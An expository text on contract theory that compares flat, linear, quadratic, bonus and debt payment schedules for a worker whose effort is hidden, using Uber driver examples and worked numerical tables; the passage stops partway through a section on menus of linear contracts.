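# Quadratic Payment Schedules for Hidden Effort

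## Hidden effort, quadratic cost and straight-line pay

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how people should pay or charge each other when one side knows something the other does not. Much of it rests on the principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent to work. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, so pay can depend only on what the principal does see, usually output. An agent who bears the whole cost of effort but collects only part of the proceeds will tend to work too little, a problem economists call moral hazard.

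A payment schedule is the rule that turns output into pay, such as a flat wage or a commission. A quadratic schedule includes a term in the square of output, so each further unit earns the agent more than the one before. It is not obvious that a principal ever gains from this curvature, because under the simplest assumptions a linear schedule already gets the agent to work as hard as anyone could want.

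When a driver in India finds passengers through Uber, Uber is the principal and the driver is the agent, even though the passengers hand over the money. The app records trips and fares, but Uber does not see much of the effort behind them, such as driving on when tired. Rediff's *Uber Switches To New Model To Retain Drivers, Navigate GST* reports that Uber took 15 to 20 per cent of a driver's fare under its commission system. Business Standard's *Uber adopts 'zero-commission model' for autorickshaw drivers in India* reported that Uber dropped the commission for autorickshaws in February 2025 and began to charge a subscription fee. Tax rules and competition from rivals that took no commission both contributed to the switch, so it is not evidence that Uber was thinking about effort. But it replaced a share of output with a fixed fee, a difference that matters a great deal in theory.

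Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, give the usual order of moves. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. An agent who accepts chooses an effort level, output appears, and the two sides settle up as the contract prescribes. The take-it-or-leave-it offer seems to give the principal all the bargaining power. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, treats this as a modelling convenience, since one can always set the agent's outside option at the level competing principals would push it to.

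### The base model

The agent's effort e produces output x = e. Effort costs him c e²/2, where c > 0 measures how fast work becomes tiring. Each unit of output is worth 1 to the principal. Both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average money (for the agent, net of effort cost). If the agent refuses the contract, he gets his outside option U, which is zero unless stated otherwise.

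If output equals effort, the principal can work out effort from output, so effort isn't really hidden. As Rasmusen points out, unobservable effort is no problem in itself when the contract can depend on something perfectly correlated with it. The principal could use what Rasmusen calls a forcing contract, which sets a target output and pays nothing for any other result. But the principal needs to know c to pick the target, and the contract works poorly once luck also affects output. The straight-line contracts below handle luck much better, and the case without luck is just the easiest one in which to derive them.

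The first best is the effort and surplus that would result if the two sides could observe effort and write it into the contract. Total surplus is e − c e²/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs c e, so surplus peaks where c e = 1, at e = 1/c. The surplus is then 1/c − 1/(2c) = 1/(2c). With c = 0.01, the driver would earn fares of 100 at an effort cost of 50, leaving a surplus of 50.

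Suppose the principal pays a flat wage a. The agent's payoff is a − c e²/2, which is highest at e = 0. Rasmusen concludes that the agent would take the job and exert no effort, so the principal offers a wage of zero.

With a share s of output, the agent's payoff is s e − c e²/2. The agent works until the pay for one more unit of effort equals its cost, s = c e, so effort is s/c. Alfred Marshall described the same stopping point in 1890 for a farmer who owes half the crop to a landlord. The farmer does only work that returns at least twice what would be enough to reward it.

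The loss from sharing is (1 − s)²/(2c), which grows with the square of the share the agent gives up, so modest commissions reduce surplus only slightly in this model. If Uber takes 20 per cent, the driver's effort falls from 100 to 80 and surplus falls from 50 to 48. If Uber takes half, effort falls to 50 and surplus to 37.5.

The condition s = c e is an instance of the incentive constraint, which requires that the effort the principal wants also gives the agent the highest payoff under the schedule. For any smooth schedule, the slope of pay at the chosen output must therefore equal the marginal cost of effort there. First-best effort has a marginal cost of 1, so pay must have a slope of 1 at that point.

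### Why the cost is quadratic

Theorists mostly choose quadratic cost because it makes the problem easy to solve. Its marginal cost, c e, is a straight line through the origin, so the incentive constraint gives effort as the incentive divided by c. *Dynamic programming approach to principal-agent problems* (2015), which studies agents who adjust their effort continuously over time, calls the assumption "important for tractability" and derives the same formula for optimal effort. *Optimal Contract Design with Quadratic Effort Cost* (2025) still uses the assumption, adding up c/2 times effort squared over the life of a contract.

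The base model has a simple solution because it combines quadratic cost with linear output and risk neutrality. Quadratic cost alone does not guarantee one. Rasmusen works through a case in which the agent's disutility is e², but both output and the agent's utility from money are logarithmic. The resulting equation cannot be solved by hand, so Rasmusen found the optimal effort, about 0.77, by computer.

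Assuming quadratic cost also means assuming that the agent's effort rises in proportion to the share, so that a 1 per cent larger share brings 1 per cent more effort. If the cost were c e³/3, effort would be √(s/c), and a 1 per cent larger share would bring only about 0.5 per cent more effort.

Two field experiments found responses close to proportional. In *Moral Hazard* (2019), Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues worked with the development organisation BRAC in Uganda, which leased plots to 304 women who had all agreed to hand over half their output. The researchers then let a randomly chosen group keep 75 per cent. If cost is quadratic, output should rise by 50 per cent, since 0.75 is one and a half times 0.5. It rose by 60 per cent. Another group kept the 50 per cent share and received an extra payment that did not depend on output. Their output did not change significantly, which fits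 the model, in which a fixed payment does not affect effort.

The match is less close than it appears, because the researchers attribute only about half of the increase to greater use of inputs such as labour, tools and fertiliser. They attribute the rest to a move to riskier crops, a choice the base model does not include.

In the other experiment, *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) offered some Uber drivers a virtual lease, under which a driver paid a fixed sum and Uber waived its percentage fee. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in pay for driving raised the amount drivers drove by about 1.2 per cent, and by more among those who took the lease. This measures how drivers shift work towards better-paid periods, which is not quite the same as effort in the model. The two studies do not show that effort cost is quadratic, but they don't make that look like a bad approximation.

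### A fixed fee restores full effort

If the agent keeps all output and pays a fixed fee F, then w(x) = x − F and the agent's payoff is e − c e²/2 − F. The fee doesn't depend on effort, so the agent picks e = 1/c, the first best. The agent's payoff is then 1/(2c) − F, so the principal can charge an agent with no outside option up to 1/(2c). In the running example, the driver earns 100 in fares, pays a fee of 50 and bears an effort cost of 50, so Uber gets the entire surplus.

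Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, calls this "selling the firm to the agent" and gives a short proof that no contract does better for the principal. Under any contract, the principal's and agent's payoffs add up to the surplus from the agent's action. That surplus cannot exceed its first-best level, and the agent must receive at least U, so the principal gets at most the first-best surplus minus U. The principal can reach this maximum by charging a fee of that size.

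The proof does not use quadratic cost. It also holds when output is uncertain, because a risk-neutral agent who keeps all output weighs average output against effort cost, just as a planner would. Harris and Raviv (1979) similarly found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent's actions. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), takes the point as settled and assumes a risk-averse agent from the start, since otherwise there would be no problem to study.

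Convex pay is therefore unnecessary in this benchmark. A straight line with a slope of 1 and a suitable fee already gives the principal the largest possible payoff, so justifying a quadratic schedule first requires a reason why that line is unavailable or too expensive.

### What curvature means

All the schedules so far are special cases of

w(x) = a + s x + k x²/2,

where a is the fixed part, s is the slope at zero output and k is the curvature. The slope at output x is s + k x. Pay is convex when its slope rises with output, and quadratic pay with a positive k is the case where the slope rises at a constant rate. Here are three schedules for the driver with c = 0.01, chosen so that each pays 50 when fares reach 100.

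| Schedule | Pay at x = 0 | Pay at x = 50 | Pay at x = 100 | Slope at 0, 50 and 100 | Effort chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Linear: x − 50 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 1, 1, 1 | 100 |
| Quadratic: −25 + 0.5x + 0.005x²/2 | −25 | 6.25 | 50 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 100 |

Under the quadratic schedule, the agent raises effort until s + k e = c e, so e = s/(c − k). This is a maximum only if k is smaller than c. Otherwise pay curves upward at least as fast as effort cost does, and the agent's payoff has no single peak. With s = 0.5 and c − k = 0.005, effort is 100.

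The linear and quadratic schedules lead to the same effort and the same pay, and both leave the driver with zero after effort cost, so the principal has no reason to prefer either. They differ only at outputs the driver does not choose. A driver who earned nothing would owe 50 under the straight line and 25 under the curve. In the benchmark this difference has no effect, but it matters once the driver cannot pay what he owes.

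### Limits on the payment

The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much from the contract as from the outside option, so average pay minus effort cost must be at least U. The principal must not lose money, so average pay cannot exceed average output. At first-best effort, average pay must therefore lie between 1/(2c) + U and 1/c. For the driver with no outside option, that range is 50 to 100, which corresponds to a fee from 50 down to 0.

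Where pay falls in that range depends on bargaining power. If agents compete for one principal, pay is at the bottom, and if principals compete for agents, it rises until the principal makes no profit. Effort is the same at either end because, in this model, the agent's wealth doesn't affect how he trades money against effort.

Changing a within the range moves money from one side to the other without changing effort. The schedule can't be scaled as freely, because multiplying it by a constant also changes its slope and therefore effort. If Uber halved every payment under x − 50, the new schedule would be 0.5x − 25. The driver would cut effort to 50, receive nothing, and bear an effort cost of 12.5, so he or she would refuse the contract.

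Under limited liability, pay also can never fall below a floor, either because the agent has no more money to lose or because the law forbids taking it. Carroll sets this floor at zero, so the line x − 1/(2c) falls below it whenever output is less than 1/(2c). A principal who may use only straight lines that never fall below zero chooses one that induces half the first-best effort.

Laffont and Martimort show what such a floor costs in a version with only two outcomes, success and failure. Suppose effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Without a floor, the principal can pay 15 after success and take 10 after failure. Average pay is then 10 with effort and 0 without it, which just covers the cost of effort. With a floor at zero, the principal can no longer take money after failure, but the gap between the two payments must still be 25 to make effort worthwhile.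 So the principal pays 25 after success, and average pay doubles to 20. The extra 10 is a rent, which is money the agent receives beyond the cost of effort and the outside option. The principal now asks for effort only when it adds at least 20 to expected output, even though any gain above 10 would exceed the cost of effort.

Hidden ability also undermines the fixed fee. Suppose some drivers have c = 0.02, so that the most surplus they can produce is 25, and Uber cannot tell them from the drivers with c = 0.01. A fee of 50 turns away the less able drivers. A fee of 25 keeps everyone but leaves each abler driver a rent of 25. Drivers who accept still work at their own first best, but Uber can't collect all the surplus they produce without turning others away.

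A risk-averse agent dislikes carrying all the risk in output and would accept lower average pay for a steadier income. In Stiglitz's 1974 model of farm tenancy, every tenant pays a pure fixed rent if and only if all workers are risk-neutral. Rasmusen gives the example of a Broadway producer who could in principle buy the show from its investors for a flat sum. The producer may not have the money or may not want to bear the whole risk, which is why producers seek investors in the first place.

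Uber drivers were also wary of the fixed fee. Angrist and colleagues found that many declined an inexpensive lease that would have left them better off. The base model's participation constraint implies that all of them would have accepted, so a principal who set the fee at the full 1/(2c) would probably lose many agents who would accept under the model.

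## Certain output and pay that cannot be negative

A fixed fee works only if the agent can pay it. Suppose the driver has no savings, so Uber can neither charge a fee in advance nor collect a debt afterwards. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, argue that virtually everyone who signs a contract has some lower limit on what they receive. Minimum-wage laws limit how little an employee can be paid, and an entrepreneur's equity cannot be worth less than zero.

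Quadratic pay restores effort most directly when luck does not affect output and the fee is ruled out because pay cannot be negative. The examples below use c = 1 and U = 0, so first-best effort is 1 and the largest possible surplus is 1/2. For the driver with c = 0.01, every amount of output or money is 100 times as large, and every curvature is one hundredth as large.

### Half the effort from a straight line

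Without a fee, straight-line pay is w(x) = s x. A negative fixed part would push pay below zero at low output, and a positive one would cost the principal money without changing effort. The agent chooses e = s, so the principal keeps (1 − s)s, which is largest at s = 1/2. Effort is then 1/2 and the principal's profit is 1/4. The agent receives 1/4 and bears an effort cost of 1/8, which leaves a rent of 1/8.

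More effort would still add more to output than it costs the agent, but the principal has no reason to pay for it. To get effort e, the principal must pay the agent a share e of all e units of output, which comes to e², twice the agent's effort cost. Raising effort slightly costs the principal 2e per extra unit, half to cover the agent's extra effort and half to pay a higher rate on output the agent was already producing. The principal stops raising effort where 2e equals 1, the output from an extra unit of effort.

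*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) generalizes this doubling. If the cost of effort is proportional to effort raised to some exponent, linear pay equals the cost multiplied by that exponent. With a cost of e³/3, the principal would pay three times the cost, the best share would be 1/3, and effort would be about 58 per cent of the first best. The figure of one half is therefore specific to quadratic cost.

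Laffont and Martimort reach an equivalent condition in a model with luck, where effort e is the probability of success and the agent has no money to lose. If success is worth ΔS more than failure and effort costs ψ(e), the principal's best effort level satisfies

ΔS = ψ′(e) + e ψ″(e).

The term ψ′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, and e ψ″(e) is the extra rent the principal must give up to get a little more effort. With ψ(e) = c e²/2, both terms equal c e, so effort is ΔS/(2c), half the first-best level.

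In that model, half is the most the principal would want under any contract, linear or not. Gottlieb and Moreira note that a contract is a fixed payment plus a bonus, because output takes only two values. Any two payments lie on a straight line, so every contract is linear. Curvature can help only when output takes at least three values.

### Adding curvature

Rasmusen describes Grossman and Hart's procedure for finding the best contract. The first step is to find the schedules that induce each effort level, the second is to identify the cheapest schedule for each level, and the last is to choose the effort level. The same order works for w(x) = s x + k x²/2 with the curvature k fixed at a value below 1.

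With c = 1, the agent's choice under a quadratic schedule, s/(c − k), becomes s/(1 − k). To induce effort e, the principal must therefore set s = (1 − k)e. Total pay is then

(1 − k)e² + k e²/2 = (2 − k)e²/2,

and the principal's profit is e − (2 − k)e²/2. The best plan has

- effort 1/(2 − k),
- profit 1/(2(2 − k)),
- rent (1 − k)/(2(2 − k)²).

The slope at zero output that goes with this plan is s = (1 − k)/(2 − k).

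| Curvature k | Slope at zero s | Effort | Profit | Rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.480 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.041 | 0.496 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

As k approaches 1, effort approaches the first best, rent approaches zero and the principal gets almost the entire surplus. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 increases profit by a third but reduces the agent's rent by only about a tenth, because most of the gain comes from extra effort. Above k = 0.5, effort has less room to rise, and most of the principal's further gain comes from reducing the agent's rent.

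For any other cost parameter, effort is 1/(2c − k), profit is half the effort, and rent is (c − k)/(2(2c − k)²). If Uber could not charge the driver a fee, a curvature of 0.005 would raise the driver's effort from 50 to about 67 and Uber's profit from 25 to about 33. The driver's rent would fall from 12.5 to 11.1.

### Why pay should follow cost

Under the half share, the agent earns 0.5 for every unit of output. The early units take little effort. At an output of 0.1, the marginal cost is 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.4 between pay and marginal cost. The gap narrows as marginal cost rises and closes at an output of 0.5, where the agent stops. Plotted against output, the gap forms a triangle with base and height 1/2, and its area is the agent's rent, 1/8.

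With curvature, the principal can start at a low rate and raise it as effort becomes more costly. In the row with k = 0.9, the rate starts at about 0.09 and reaches 0.91 at the last unit. The agent still works until the rate equals the marginal cost, but earns very little above cost on the earlier units. In the limit, the rate equals marginal cost at every output, so pay only covers the agent's cost of effort. A principal who could observe effort would pay the same amount, as in the first-best benchmark in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, where the principal pays exactly the cost of the chosen action.

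This seems to conflict with the usual textbook account, in which a floor on pay leaves a risk-neutral agent with a rent and leads the principal to ask for too little effort. Dean (2017), in *Game Theory*, teaches that when such a floor binds, the participation constraint generally does not. In Dean's example, the agent earns a rent because an agent who shirks can still succeed by luck, with probability p, while one who works always succeeds. The cheapest contract that induces work leaves the agent a rent of p/(1 − p) times the cost of effort. The rent equals the cost of effort at p = 0.5 and is a ninth of it at p = 0.1. At p = 0 the rent is zero, because an agent who shirks never succeeds, so the principal can pay for success alone and pay no more than the cost of effort.

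Random output and linear pay can each create rent, and the sharecropping model in Laffont and Martimort can be used to separate their effects. In the earlier two-outcome example, the payments had to differ by 25 and the floor on pay left the agent a rent of 10. Suppose success is a harvest worth 110 and failure is a harvest worth 10. A landlord who can offer only a share of the crop must offer a quarter of it to make the payments differ by 25, so the tenant receives 27.5 or 2.5. Average pay rises from 20 to 22.5, and the rent rises from 10 to 12.5. Random output combined with the floor therefore accounts for 10 of the rent, and linear pay accounts for the other 2.5.

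When output is certain, the straight line accounts for all of it. It also halves the principal's profit, from 1/2 to 1/4. Linear contracts can do much worse. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) proves that when the agent has n possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best linear one. In a less extreme example from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the principal earns 3.5 with the best contract and 3 with the best linear one.

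Society loses less than the principal does. In *The Cost of Moral Hazard and Limited Liability in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues measure the damage from limited liability by dividing welfare at the socially best effort by welfare at the effort the agent chooses, and look for the largest possible ratio. Here the ratio is 1/2 divided by 3/8, or 4/3.

### The knife edge

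Since the best slope at zero output shrinks towards zero as k rises, it is tempting to drop it and pay k x²/2. The agent's payoff is then (k − c)x²/2, and there are three cases:

- If k is below c, every unit of effort loses money, so the agent does nothing.
- If k equals c, every output gives the agent a payoff of zero, so the agent is indifferent among all of them.
- If k is above c, more output is always better for the agent, who produces as much as is physically possible.

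With c = 1, the agent exerts no effort if the curvature is 0.99, but a curvature of 1.01 could ruin the principal. For example, if the agent can produce 10 units, the principal receives output worth 10 and owes 50.5.

When k = c, the result depends on how the agent breaks the tie. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) follows the standard convention that an agent with several equally good actions picks the one the principal prefers. Carroll instead makes a recommended action part of the contract, which settles what the agent does. Either way, effort is 1 and the principal gets the full surplus of 1/2. But the convention is harder to accept here than in Carroll's limited-liability model, where the optimal contract makes the agent indifferent between the target action and the next one down, because here the agent is equally willing not to work at all.

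A slight change to the payments can make the desired action the agent's only best choice, as *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) mentions in a footnote. With s = 0.01 and k = 0.99, the agent's best effort is exactly 1, and the principal gives up only 0.005 in rent. However, the agent would lose only 0.00125 by stopping at half the target. Under a straight line with a slope of 1, he would lose 0.125, a hundred times as much. Nearly matched pay therefore requires an agent who cares about very small differences.

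### How far the payment can be scaled

The principal can avoid runaway output by holding pay constant once output reaches the target. Let pay be k x²/2 up to the target, x = 1, and k/2 beyond it. No agent will produce more than 1, because further effort earns nothing more. If k is above 1, the agent's payoff rises until output reaches 1, so he produces exactly 1.

The agent then earns k/2 at an effort cost of 1/2, and accepts if (k − 1)/2 is at least U. The principal keeps 1 − k/2 and avoids a loss if k is at most 2. The scale of the payment must therefore satisfy

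1 + 2U ≤ k ≤ 2.

At the bottom of this band the principal gets all the surplus above U, and at the top the agent gets the entire surplus. If the outside option U is worth 0.25, k must lie between 1.5 and 2. At U = 0.5 only k = 2 works. When U exceeds 0.5 no k works, because the agent can get more elsewhere than the entire surplus of 1/2. When U = 0, the bottom of the band is the knife edge, so the principal should set k slightly above it.

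Effort is 1 throughout the band, so under the capped curve the principal can scale every payment up or down within it and change only how the two sides divide the surplus. Under straight-line pay with a fee, by contrast, halving every payment also halved the slope and with it the driver's effort. For a driver with no outside option, the band runs from k = 0.01 to k = 0.02, and pay at fares of 100 runs from 50 to 100, the same range that participation allowed under the fixed fee.

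A higher scale also protects the principal against underestimating the agent's cost. At k = 1.2, any agent whose c is below 1.2 still produces 1 if he has no better option, but the principal pays 0.6 instead of 0.5.

### When the principal misjudges the cost

All of this requires the principal to know c quite precisely. If s = 0.1 and k = 0.9 with no cap, effort is 0.1/(c − 0.9). Effort is then 1, as planned, when c = 1, but 0.5 when c = 1.1 and 2 when c = 0.95. Under a straight line with a slope of 1, the three efforts would be 1, 0.91 and 1.05. Near c = 1, a 1 per cent error in c changes effort by about 10 per cent under the curve and by 1 per cent under the line.

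The overshoot harms the principal more than the shortfall does. An agent with c = 0.95 produces 2, twice the planned output, but is also paid 2, so the principal's profit falls from 0.45 to zero. The principal loses money on any more able agent, meaning one with a lower c. If c is 0.9 or lower, the agent's best output has no upper limit.

*Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) lists this kind of sensitivity among the general faults of optimal contracts. Hart and Holmstrom, in a 1987 survey that Gottlieb and Moreira quote, thought it conflicted with real pay schemes, which are simpler and vary little from one setting to another.

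The problem is much smaller with less curvature. With k = 0.5 and s = 1/3, effort is 0.67 at c = 1, 0.56 at c = 1.1 and 0.74 at c = 0.95. The principal earns more than under the half share in all three cases. Capping pay at x = 1 also prevents the overshoot under the steeper curve, but not the shortfall.

### Would a single bonus do as well?

If output reveals effort, the principal could pay 0.5, or slightly more, for reaching x = 1 and nothing otherwise. Rasmusen calls this a threshold contract and shows that it can induce the same effort at the same wage as a suitable linear contract. In his numerical example, the linear contract includes a fixed payment of −7. If pay could not be negative, the principal would have to give up that linear contract but could still use the threshold contract.

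The objection is correct and applies fully to the capped curve k x²/2. Under that schedule, an agent with any quadratic cost chooses either x = 1 or no effort. He chooses x = 1 if k exceeds c, which is also when a bonus of k/2 for reaching x = 1 exceeds his effort cost of c/2. So the curve and the bonus lead to the same effort, pay and profit for every value of c, and the bonus is easier to explain.

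The principal could also pay x − 0.45 when that is positive and nothing otherwise. The agent then keeps everything above 0.45, like the owner of a firm that owes 0.45 to a lender. Economists call this a debt contract, and Gottlieb and Moreira credit Innes with showing in 1990 that it is optimal under limited liability in a broad class of models with luck. It is also convex, but its slope jumps once, at 0.45, instead of rising steadily.

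The next table compares these options. Each cell gives the agent's effort and then the principal's profit.

| Schedule | c = 0.95 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half share: 0.5x | 0.53; 0.26 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.45; 0.23 | 0.42; 0.21 |
| Gentle curve: x/3 + x²/4 | 0.74; 0.36 | 0.67; 0.33 | 0.56; 0.29 | 0.48; 0.26 |
| Steep curve: 0.1x + 0.45x² | 2.00; 0 | 1.00; 0.45 | 0.50; 0.34 | 0.33; 0.25 |
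| Steep curve, flat beyond x = 1 | 1.00; 0.45 | 1.00; 0.45 | 0.50; 0.34 | 0.33; 0.25 |
| Bonus of 0.55 at x = 1 | 1.00; 0.45 | 1.00; 0.45 | 1.00; 0.45 | 0; 0 |
| x − 0.45, never below zero | 1.05; 0.45 | 1.00; 0.45 | 0.91; 0.45 | 0; 0 |

At c = 1.1 the agent is indifferent between working for the bonus and not working, and the table assumes that he works. For errors of up to 10 per cent, the bonus and the debt contract are at least as good for the principal as either curve. At c = 1.2 the agent gives up under both contracts because he can no longer cover his effort cost. The curves still bring some effort, because the first units of output pay him more than they cost him. This advantage comes from the linear term s x, which the purely quadratic schedule lacks.

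The advantage is also fairly narrow. A principal who expects c might be as high as 1.2 can raise the bonus to 0.6 and earn 0.4 for any c in the table's range, so the curve helps mainly with errors the principal did not foresee. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes on uncertainty, warns that a principal needs precise information to set a threshold well, and gives the example of a salesman who stops trying late in the year because the quota is out of reach.

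A curve also pays for unfinished work. Suppose the agent aims for 1 but falls ill and stops at 0.8, after bearing an effort cost of 0.32. He gets nothing under the bonus but 0.352 under a curve with k = 1.1. The model does not include this kind of risk, but a worker who fears it would want a larger bonus before accepting the job.

When luck also affects output, the best contract with a floor on pay is often still a bonus or a debt contract. Poblete Lavanchy and Spulber (2012), in *The form of incentive contracts*, find that either debt or a capped bonus can be optimal, depending on whether the return to giving the agent incentives rises or falls as conditions improve. Wang and Hu (2021), in *Moral hazard with limited liability*, find optimal contracts with one or two tiers of bonuses. Neither result shows that a quadratic schedule in particular is optimal.

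One advantage of the matched curve over a single bonus is that the principal can change the target without rewriting the schedule, because pay of x²/2 covers the agent's cost at every output. Suppose demand falls and each unit is worth only 0.5. The best output is now 0.5, which is worth 0.25 and costs the principal 0.125. Under the old bonus, the agent would still produce 1, and the principal would pay 0.5 for output worth 0.5. Under the curve, the agent is willing to produce the smaller amount on request, although the principal may have to add a token payment because the agent otherwise gains nothing by complying.

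## Hidden ability and the derivation of a quadratic schedule

When every agent had the same known cost and output was certain, a single well-placed bonus did about as well as a curve, because the principal wanted only one output. A principal who hires people of differing ability wants more output from some than from others, but cannot tell how able each person is. The schedule then has to set pay over a range of outputs, so its shape matters. In the case worked out here, the best schedule of any shape is exactly quadratic.

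An agent with ability θ who exerts effort e produces output x = θ + e, and the effort costs him e²/2. Ability is the output he gets without trying, such as the fares a driver earns from knowing where passengers wait. The agent knows θ before he signs, while the principal knows only that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both are risk-neutral, the agent's outside option is worth zero, and he can always hold output back.

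If the principal could see ability, every agent would work until the marginal cost of effort reached 1. Average output would be 1.5, pay would just cover the effort cost of 0.5, and profit would be 1. Ray's (2012) lecture notes, *Microeconomics 2*, show that hidden ability costs the principal nothing if both sides sign before the agent learns it. In this example, the agent would keep all output and pay a fee of 1, which would leave him with zero on average. An agent who already knew that his ability was below 0.5 would refuse that fee.

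### How rent builds up with ability

Suppose the principal asks agents of ability 0.5 for one unit of output and pays them 0.125, which just covers their effort cost. An agent of ability 0.6 can produce the same unit with effort of 0.4, at a cost of 0.08. He could therefore gain 0.045 by pretending to have ability 0.5, so the principal must leave him at least that much surplus, whatever output she asks of him.

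Laffont and Martimort call models of this kind "false moral hazard." Output involves no luck, so an agent who has decided how much to produce has no further choice about effort. The principal cannot tell whether a given output came from an able agent who put in little effort or a less able one who worked hard. Hidden effort therefore adds no cost beyond the cost of hidden ability. In other models, the principal cannot always solve the two problems one at a time, and *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels, 2024) provides tests for when this is possible.

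An agent whose ability is higher by a small amount δ can match his neighbour's output with δ less effort, which saves him about e δ. Rent must therefore rise with ability at a rate equal to effort. Writing R(θ) for the rent of an agent of ability θ,

R(θ) = R(0) + ∫₀^θ e(t) dt.

An agent's rent is thus the rent of the least able agent plus the sum of the efforts that the principal asks of all agents with abilities between theirs. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, obtain the same formula in a model where θ is a shock to output that the agent sees before he chooses his effort. In one of their examples, a team member knows how hard his teammates worked, but the principal sees only the team's total.

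The formula keeps agents from imitating others of nearly the same ability. Ray proves that it also keeps them from imitating anyone else, whether more or less able, as long as extra output takes less effort for abler agents and output never falls as ability rises.

### From the principal's objective to x²/4

The principal's profit from an agent is his output minus his effort cost and his rent. Extra effort from agents of ability θ raises the rent of everyone abler than they are, and those people make up a share 1 − θ of all agents. Average rent is therefore R(0) plus the average of (1 − θ)e(θ). Setting R(0) aside for the moment, the principal maximizes the average of

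θ + e − e²/2 − (1 − θ)e = θ + θe − e²/2.

For each θ this is largest at e = θ, so output is x = 2θ. Output rises with ability, as Ray's condition requires.

At the margin, more effort e from agents of ability θ adds 1 − e to the surplus each of them produces and costs the principal 1 − θ in rent to abler agents. No agent is abler than one with θ = 1, so the principal asks that agent for first-best effort. The share of abler agents grows as θ falls, so the principal asks for less effort, and for almost none when θ is near 0.

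Pay has to cover effort cost and rent. With e = θ the effort cost is θ²/2, and adding up effort from 0 to θ gives a rent of θ²/2 as well. Pay is therefore θ², and since θ = x/2 the schedule is

w(x) = x²/4.

In the notation of the earlier sections, a and s are zero and k is 1/2, so the schedule has half the curvature of the effort cost. For drivers with c = 0.01 and ability between 0 and 100, the schedule would be x²/400. A driver of ability 50 would bring in fares of 100 and receive 25.

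The agent's payoff, x²/4 − (x − θ)²/2, confirms the result. Its derivative is x/2 − (x − θ), which is zero at x = 2θ. The second derivative is −1/2 at every output, so this is the only peak. The schedule is also well below k = 1, where the payoff would no longer have a peak.

| Ability | Effort | Output | Pay | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.438 |
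| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The principal keeps x − x²/4, which resembles an income tax. Its marginal rate is 100 per cent on the first unit and falls steadily to zero at x = 2. Under the tax that Laffont and Martimort derive, the most productive people likewise pay nothing on their last unit of income. They report that this surprising result caused much debate among tax theorists.

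### Participation and the scale of pay

The participation constraint of the least able agent determines the constant a, the fixed part of the payment. He produces nothing and bears no effort cost, so his payoff is a, and he accepts if a is at least zero. The principal sets a to zero because every agent would collect any increase without working harder. All other agents receive more than they need to accept, and this rent averages 1/6.

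If every agent had an outside option worth 0.1, the principal could add 0.1 to every payment and keep them all, for a profit of 0.567. If the principal added only 0.095, agents with ability below 0.1 would leave, but profit would rise to 0.572. Ray describes such exclusion as a common outcome when the least able agents bring in less than it costs to keep them.

With an outside option of zero, the participation constraint doesn't limit how far the payments can be scaled up or down. Any agent can produce θ without effort and collect the payment for it, so he never loses by accepting. But scaling the payments changes effort, because an agent paid k x²/2 produces θ/(1 − k). If the principal halves every payment, profit falls from 0.667 to 0.593. Raising every payment by half reduces profit to zero, and doubling every payment gives agents a reason to produce without limit.

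### What the curve adds to a straight line

Under a linear payment schedule with slope s, every agent exerts effort s regardless of ability. The principal can charge a fee of at most s²/2 without losing the least able agent, and average profit at that fee is 1/2 + s/2 − s²/2. The best slope is 1/2, with a fee of 1/8 and a profit of 0.625. By turning away roughly the least able tenth of agents, the principal can charge a higher fee and earn about 0.631. The table gives averages over all agents, counting those turned away as zero.

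| Schedule | Who accepts | Profit | Rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best, ability visible | everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x²/4 | everyone | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| x/2 − 1/8 | everyone | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| 0.549x − 0.204 | ability above 0.097 | 0.631 | 0.224 | 0.855 |
| x − 1/2 | everyone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| x − 3/4 | ability above 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.844 |
| No pay | everyone | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

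The principal earns about 7 per cent more with the curve than with the best line that keeps everyone. This figure understates the curve's effect on incentives, because a principal who paid nothing would still collect 0.5 from output that takes no effort. The line adds 0.125 to this and the curve adds 0.167, a third more.

Average effort, however, is 0.5 under both schedules. The curve moves effort from less able agents to abler ones, which lowers total surplus because the last units of effort from a hard worker cost more than the first units from an idle one. The principal still gains, but only because rent falls by more than surplus does. In the previous section, part of the case for curvature was that it brought effort closer to the first best.

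### The same curve as a menu of lines

A principal who dislikes curves can offer a menu of straight lines instead. The tangent to x²/4 at the output 2θ is

θx − θ²,

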